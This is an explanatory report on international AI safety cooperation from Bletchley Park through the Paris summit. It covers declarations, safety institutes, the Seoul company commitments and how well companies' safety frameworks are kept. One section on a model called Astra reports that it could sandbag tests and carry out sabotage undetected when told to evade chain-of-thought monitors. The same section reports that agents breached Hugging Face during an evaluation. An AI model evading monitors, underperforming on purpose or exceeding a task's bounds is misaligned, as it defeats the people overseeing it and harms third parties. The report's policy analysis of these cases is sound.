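# International cooperation on AI safety and security: the summits since Bletchley Park and the joint guidance of national agencies

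## What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Governments cooperate to limit serious harm from artificial intelligence through declarations, shared reports, joint tests and common technical advice. This cooperation took its present shape at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which creates no legal duties. Governments have relied mainly on non-binding agreements since then.

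### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A model that gives a terrorist workable help with a chemical weapon is a safety problem. AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and whatever they connect to against attack and unauthorised use. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model) is a security problem. It may soon become a safety problem too, because whoever holds the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards.

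Officials used these terms more loosely in 2023. The pre-summit paper *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which could cover almost anything. The names of public bodies are not a reliable guide to their work either. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now called the AI Security Institute, yet in April 2026 it published work on whether AI models would sabotage safety research, which is a question about control.

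### Why the United Kingdom called the summit

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the idea of a British-hosted meeting on AI to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. Over the following years the government focused mostly on bias and discrimination, and left existing regulators to deal with AI where it was used. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 strengthened the worry that this approach did not address the risks of the most advanced models.

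Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave his reasons for the summit a week beforehand, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations building it, that competition gave them an incentive to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to act together without one. He proposed a public testing body and an international meeting rather than a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible rules for a technology that governments did not yet understand.

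The summit also reflected national ambition. According to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*, Sunak had spoken that summer of making the country the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Ritchie and colleagues caution that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's market power and China's economic weight. A host in that position can convene talks, draft texts and offer expertise, but it has little power to compel anyone.

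About 150 people attended. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, and international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the governments. The Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* summarises an article in which its Europe director and a co-author criticised the summit for favouring large technology companies over civil society and for dwelling on far-fetched existential risks. The complaint about civil society looks weak on numbers alone, because the official list includes 46 universities, research bodies and civil society groups. It is stronger when applied to who made the agreements, because the summit's statement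 on testing names only governments and companies as participants.

The invitation to China caused a dispute in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Sunak Announces AI Safety Institute Amid Calls for Moratorium* reported that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had added to the pressure on him over it, and that a week before the summit he could not say for certain whether Chinese officials would come. They did, and China endorsed the Declaration alongside the United States. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both countries signed. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. That seems right as far as it goes, because a text from the United States and its allies alone would not have applied to the Chinese government or the developers it oversees.

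China did not, however, join the second day's statement on testing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) that China also attended the next summit without signing its declaration. Brookings suspects that Beijing is reluctant to join arrangements it regards as Western-centred, but says the reason is not clear.

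### The text of the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and familiar concerns such as privacy, bias, fairness and deceptive content. It then identifies two sources of substantial risk from frontier models. People may misuse them deliberately, or people may fail to keep proper control of them because the models do not behave as intended. The signatories say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that amplify disinformation. They also say the risks are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

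The strongest phrase in the Declaration is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which covers both deliberate and unintentional harm. Sunak had lobbied for language of this kind, as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported about two weeks before the summit in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. The Declaration's main diplomatic achievement is probably that 28 countries with very different politics accepted the word "catastrophic".

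For future work the governments set themselves an agenda with two strands:

- **Shared evidence.** They will identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a scientific understanding of those risks, which they will keep up as capabilities grow.
- **Risk-based national policies.** Each country will develop its own policies in light of the risks and collaborate with others "as appropriate". The governments mention more transparency from developers, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and more expertise inside the public sector.

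In the national strand, the signatories state that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, so a country can regulate strictly, lightly or not at all and still comply with the declaration. They use the qualifiers "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in ten paragraphs, including in the only place where they resolve to act on frontier risks. They say that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities.

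The Bletchley Declaration does not commit any government to pass a law, test a model, spend money or report on its progress. It sets no level of danger at which anyone must stop. It creates no secretariat to continue the work between meetings and no procedure for complaints. It sets no deadlines, though it expresses the hope of meeting again in 2024. Further summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and another is due in Geneva in 2027. New Zealand, which joined on 23 October 2024, is the only country to have joined the Declaration since the first summit.

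### Declarations, pledges, guidance and treaties

The Bletchley text is a summit declaration, a statement of shared aims that governments endorse at a summit and that creates no legal duty. Three other instruments matter in this field. A company pledge is a voluntary promise by AI developers about their own conduct. Joint guidance is technical advice that one or more national agencies draft and several issue under their names, such as the advice on secure AI development that cyber security agencies published later in November 2023. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law.

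| Instrument | Who takes it on | What they undertake | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it | Shared aims, usually in general terms | No legal consequence. Other governments, legislators and the press may criticise |
| Company pledge | The companies that make it | Particular conduct, such as testing a model or publishing a safety policy | No penalty under the pledge itself. The company risks its reputation |
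| Joint guidance | Nobody. The agencies recommend, and the organisations that build or use AI decide | Nothing. It is advice | There is nothing to breach, though whoever ignores the advice keeps the risk |
| Treaty | The states that become parties to it | The duties in its text | The state is responsible under international law. The remedy depends on the treaty and may be weak |

Lawyers call declarations, pledges and guidance "soft law", but they differ. A pledge can be much more precise than a declaration, which lets outsiders check whether a company has kept it. Guidance can become binding if a regulator copies it into a rule or a customer writes it into a contract, but the legal force then comes from the rule or the contract.

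Treaties also have limits. They are slow to negotiate, and they bind states, which normally need domestic law to control companies in their territory. At Bletchley, the United Kingdom and other countries welcomed a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, were still negotiating, but nobody proposed turning the Declaration itself into a treaty.

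### The first safety institutes and the scientific report

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first on 2 November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building the capacity to evaluate models, and kept the same chair, Ian Hogarth, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute during the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) describes plans to house it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and provide environments where researchers could evaluate them.

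In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the British body three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. Its evaluations were to cover four areas:

1. capabilities that criminals or terrorists could use, for example in cyber-attacks or chemistry;
2. effects on society, such as manipulation and bias;
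3. the strength of a system's safeguards and its security;
4. abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or replicating without help.

The institute can issue warnings, but others must decide how to respond. It is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and has no say over whether companies release them. Ministers also acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do. Even so, Brookings judged in 2024 that the institutes were the most concrete outcome of the process so far. By then South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had set up their own, and the institutes have since tested models together.

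The governments also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research on behalf of governments. Bengio and his co-authors were to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and a panel of experts representing the participating countries was to advise them. The British institute supplied the secretariat. This gave the report a staff, which the Declaration does not have, and may help to explain why the report became a regular publication.

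### The understanding on testing before release

On the second day, a smaller group discussed government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the European Union, all Western or allied with the West except Singapore, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a "landmark agreement" to test models before release.

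The written statement, the chair's account of a session, is more cautious than the speech and mostly describes plans. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and will plan to share results where they can do so safely. They accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. Most of the companies in the room were American, so on this wording the main responsibility fell to the US government, and the British institute's access to American models depended on goodwill. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Neither document specifies which models, how long before release, or how much access testers should get. The agreement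 was voluntary, although UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that day that this was unclear.

Problems with access to models emerged within months. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter relayed reporting by Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute access to their models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very hard to implement. The institute's own account was more positive but did not contradict this. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* described "real engagement" from companies and said that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. By November 2024 officials had counted 16 models tested in the first year, as Hersey (2024) reported in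 *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. That total does not measure access before release, since the institute also tested models that were already public.

A company's cooperation on one model did not guarantee its cooperation on the next. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, *TIME* found in 2025 that Google DeepMind had not given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before deployment. The company replied that it had shared the model with the institute. Cooperation has still broadened, and the OECD now lists evaluations before and after deployment, on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, among the institute's core activities. The loosely worded understanding therefore helped to produce a working practice, but that practice still depends on the companies' consent.

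Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would in time need a legal or regulatory footing, according to the chair's summary. Others raised the possibility of treating certain models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, or of letting governments test models early in training. The participants left these ideas for later summits. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The British government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most advanced models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025.

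## The Seoul company commitments and whether they were kept

At Bletchley Park, AI companies reached a loose understanding that governments would test their models. Sixteen developers made more precise commitments six months later at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. They promised to state in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before they withheld it, and to publish their plans for making that decision. Governments also issued two texts at the summit. The company commitments and the two government texts are all non-binding, and each has a different set of signatories.

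### Three texts from one summit

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In it, the leaders link safety with innovation and inclusivity, support the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and "note" the companies' promises without adding to them. They also annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of government safety institutes.

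Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later. This wider group included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but signed neither government text in Seoul. The ministers were more specific about danger than governments had been at Bletchley, naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or unauthorized replication. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe.

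The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is a set of pledges by companies. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May on behalf of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. They brought the number of signatories to twenty, including three Chinese companies.

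### What the companies promised

The idea behind the Commitments predates the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces it to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy with help from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky later described the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place. He argued that companies could prepare in this way without first agreeing on whether the danger was close. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) examines the case of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards for such a model are hard to guarantee, partly because users find "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get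 round the model's refusals.

A risk threshold is a preset level of danger at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. AGORA, a database of policy documents, holds an unofficial copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which contains the opening paragraphs and eight numbered clauses. The Commitments include no procedure for checking compliance, so how much outsiders can verify depends on the wording of each clause.

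| Clause | What the company undertakes | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit, and give public reasons for later changes of approach | Whether the framework exists, when it appeared, and whether reasons accompany a change |
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which results the company publishes, but not which tests it skipped or kept to itself |
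| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain them with examples | Whether the thresholds exist and are clear. Testing whether a model has crossed one takes access to the model |
| III | Describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds | Whether the description exists. Judging the safeguards takes testing |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, continue only if the company judges the remaining risk to be below it, and otherwise neither develop nor deploy the model | The written procedure, but not the judgement |
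| V | Keep investing in better methods | Very little |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | The roles it publishes, but hardly the resources |
| VII | Be open about all of this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and tell trusted bodies more "as appropriate" | What the company publishes, but not whether it had good reason to withhold the rest |
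| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments | Whether the explanation exists. A company that involves nobody can comply by admitting it |

Clause IV matters most because it contains the only promise to stop, which covers development as well as release. But each company decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a definition, the signatories add that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they don't specify who should be able to do so.

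The Seoul commitments also let companies define thresholds in several ways, including by capability or by estimated risk. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in a test, such as finding unknown flaws in software, while a risk threshold is based on how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, which is far harder to measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as the first shared component of the published frameworks. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold has not breached the Seoul text, but it must then show, at least to itself, that its safeguards bring the risk back down.

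Critics immediately raised the lack of enforcement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the publication had asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over pre-release access to models. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the Commitments a historic first.

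### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, and a large minority of signatories have not kept it. Zhang and colleagues count twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025 and eight signatories that failed to honour their commitment. Other counts put the number missing at six. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, places in a separate group of companies that published something narrower.

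| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No safety framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

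The fairer count is that eight of the twenty companies did not comply, because the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and neither IBM nor Samsung produced one. The twelve that complied include the American developers with the most capable models, so the published frameworks cover more of the danger than one would expect from twelve companies out of twenty.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in a November 2025 update that more than half of the frameworks had appeared in 2025. But Anthropic had its policy before Seoul, and other companies might have published theirs without a summit. Nobody can separate the pledge's effect from that of public pressure or of companies' expectation that regulators would soon require such documents.

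None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Five companies from other countries have not done so either, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as a specifically Chinese failing. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before making them public. But in a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

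### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. They took the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, another gave those for governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

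Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and the older industries took decades to reach it. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A framework that combined the best provisions found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. At least some of the weakness therefore comes from what companies chose to write down, since a competitor had already written something better. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

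The results bear directly on clauses II and IV of the Seoul text:

- **Thresholds.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" usually come without a measurable condition.
- **Stopping.** Most frameworks leave a pause to the company's discretion. Final authority typically rests with its executives.
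- **Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against models that escape human control was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they hope to do.
- **New dangers.** Nine of the twelve scored zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the rest scored no more than 10%.

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were working. In February 2025 xAI had committed to external testing of its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies access to fuller versions of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind deleted a numerical example from its threshold for models that speed up AI research and added a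 provision that lets it weigh a model's additional risk against what competitors have already released.

The Seoul signatories promised to give public reasons when their approach changed, but the researchers found no clear justification for these revisions. On this evidence, xAI and Google DeepMind fell short of one of the few parts of the Commitments that outsiders can check. The changes may still reflect honest learning, and a company can tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document.

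The study covers only documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful one with a terse framework. In one example of poor follow-through from the study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### The White House pledges as a comparison

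The best comparison for judging the companies' conduct is the set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023. Apple added its name in 2024. The opening section of the Seoul text lists eight current practices that match these commitments almost item for item, from outside testing to the protection of model weights. Nine of the sixteen White House signatories also signed at Seoul, and Nvidia joined them in February 2025.

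In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague pledges, such as "protecting children".

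The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, and those in the second averaged 45%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on model weights, the most worrying result for AI security. Wang and colleagues give the average for model weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies scored at most two thirds, so the average could not exceed about 21%.

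A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures private, and under most of the White House commitments they had not promised to publish anything. Some high scores also overstate what companies did. The score for watermarking was 92%, but several companies earned those points because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark.

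Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges should be precise, suited to the kind of company making them, and publicly verifiable. The Seoul text is an improvement on the last point because its signatories promised a document by a fixed date, so anyone can now name the eight that did not deliver one. The signatories set no such date for the practices carried over from the White House list, and did not specify what evidence would show that they had complied.

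### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI released a model that had crossed one of the company's own highest-stakes thresholds. The release shows how clause IV works when a company appears to take it seriously.

OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) describes it as an internal policy that governs the precautions the company takes according to a model's risks. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

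1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
2. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts,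 it also broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. The company planned to extend access to people doing defensive security work. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that stop an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) when it seems to exceed its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

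On paper, OpenAI kept its Seoul commitments. It had published a threshold, tested the model against it, announced that the model had crossed it, and described its safeguards. Clause IV then allowed OpenAI to proceed only if it assessed that the remaining risk was below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its framework, and the clause requires only that assessment.

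It is much harder for an outsider to establish whether the belief is correct. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though other layers of defence may have caught these. Neither the announcement of 1 September nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, states what result would have led the company to hold the model back, so a reader cannot tell whether the safeguards improved enough.

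OpenAI did publish some unwelcome findings. Its monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra has more control over that text than its predecessor had. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. Clause VII calls for this kind of disclosure. It gives outsiders grounds to question the decision, though they cannot tell from it how much weight OpenAI gave the finding.

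In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and may act without the group. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is more oversight than most of the twelve companies describe, but all of it is internal to the company.

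Outside testers could examine the safeguards if they had access to the model, but the Seoul text gives them no right to it, since companies need only consider the results of independent or government evaluations "as appropriate". A California law in force since January 2026 may provide a legal check, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution, however, that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

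Development is even harder to observe than release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links OpenAI's new caution to the evidence about Astra and to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach and held back a large training run until 28 August. The public knows about these pauses because OpenAI chose to announce them.

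Capability thresholds mark when a developer should become more careful, but the breach also shows that a model below the threshold can cause serious harm. The breach involved not Astra but GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had designated neither of those two models as Critical.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic went furthest in promising to pause development, but later withdrew the promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

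Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems. The general argument is that if one developer stops alone, it takes all the losses from stopping while its competitors carry on, and the world may be no safer if less careful developers take the lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, had similarly noted in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if others proceeded with weaker safeguards.

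The previous version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had made the added risk from Anthropic's own model small. Anthropic promised that it would then openly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind and Meta also define some of their thresholds by what other models make possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such clauses, one developer that lowers its standard also lowers the baseline for the rest.

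METR's policy director called Anthropic's change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The criticism carries some weight because METR had helped develop the original policy. He was specifically worried about the loss of binary thresholds, which a model has either crossed or not, and compared the effect to boiling a frog slowly. With a clear threshold, a company has to make a decision when a model crosses it. Without one, the company can accept a series of small increases in risk, each tolerable compared with the last, and reach a level of risk it would never have accepted in a single step.

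A pause by one company would probably not have stopped the others, and openly withdrawing a promise is better than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it. But competition was a foreseeable threat to any promise to stop, and it was already intense when Anthropic signed at Seoul. A commitment that lapses under that pressure gives the public little protection when they most need it.

Anthropic's change probably did not breach the Seoul text. The opening section allows companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this lets a signatory drop its Clause IV pledge to pause, even though that clause contains no exception for competition. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for the revision. On this reading, Anthropic satisfied the Commitments while abandoning their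 strongest element. xAI and Google DeepMind made smaller changes but did not satisfy the Commitments, because they gave no clear reasons.

Frequent revision makes the record harder to follow. METR's *Published company policies* shows four further versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, numbered 3.1 to 3.4. Readers need to check which version was in force on a given date to know what the company had promised at the time.

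### The thresholds that governments meant to set

If risk thresholds applied to every developer, no company would have to stop alone, which would answer much of Anthropic's objection. Governments took up this idea in Seoul, where they agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

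The Ministerial Statement is weaker. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They assigned no body to draft the proposals. They also did not say what would happen to a proposal once made, or commit to applying any threshold to the companies in their territory. China's absence would have left a gap even if the work had succeeded.

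The promise seems to have lapsed without producing a common threshold. In late 2025, the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed still used their own thresholds. Later rules turn part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty for some companies, but let each developer choose the level at which the duty begins. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers define their own tiers of risk, while California and New York require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

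Companies and governments now agree more closely on which dangers to watch. Zhang and colleagues find the same few dangers in the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI and in Chinese official guidance, above all chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed "red lines" for these risks that resemble Western thresholds. Governments have not settled how much of a dangerous capability is too much, or who has the authority to decide that a model has reached that level.

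## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the plan for Geneva

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals for shared risk thresholds to the next summit, but the subject had changed by the time it opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. France called this meeting the AI Action Summit. India co-chaired it and held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Many more governments endorsed the Paris and New Delhi declarations than had endorsed the Bletchley one, but neither of the later declarations names any of the severe risks from frontier AI that had prompted the first summit.

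### The Paris statement

President Emmanuel Macron wanted a large and optimistic event. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The main themes were innovation, investment, culture, the environment and wider access to AI. Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. The European Commission presented a €200 billion programme, of which private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

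The governments' text from the AI Action Summit, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, sets six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentration in the AI market, and making AI sustainable. Trust and safety get one short paragraph. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to the integrity of information. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, or return to the thresholds. A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the text to civilian uses of AI.

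Counts of the signatories differ. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action, an organisation that covers sustainability, counted 63 signatories. The list the French presidency issued on 11 February has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60.

This text was worked out before the leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states voted to endorse it on 6 February. A draft leaked on the first morning of the summit, and by then governments that disliked the wording had little choice except to sign or stay out.

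The statement is more concrete on topics other than safety. Nine founding members, among them France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. It operates through Current AI, a foundation with an announced endowment of $400 million, and the French foreign ministry later reported that ten governments had signed a charter supporting it. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, also started a Coalition for Sustainable AI. The ministry reported that the coalition had nearly 140 partners, including 37 large companies and 14 countries. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use. These bodies could continue after the summit, but none of them works on severe risks.

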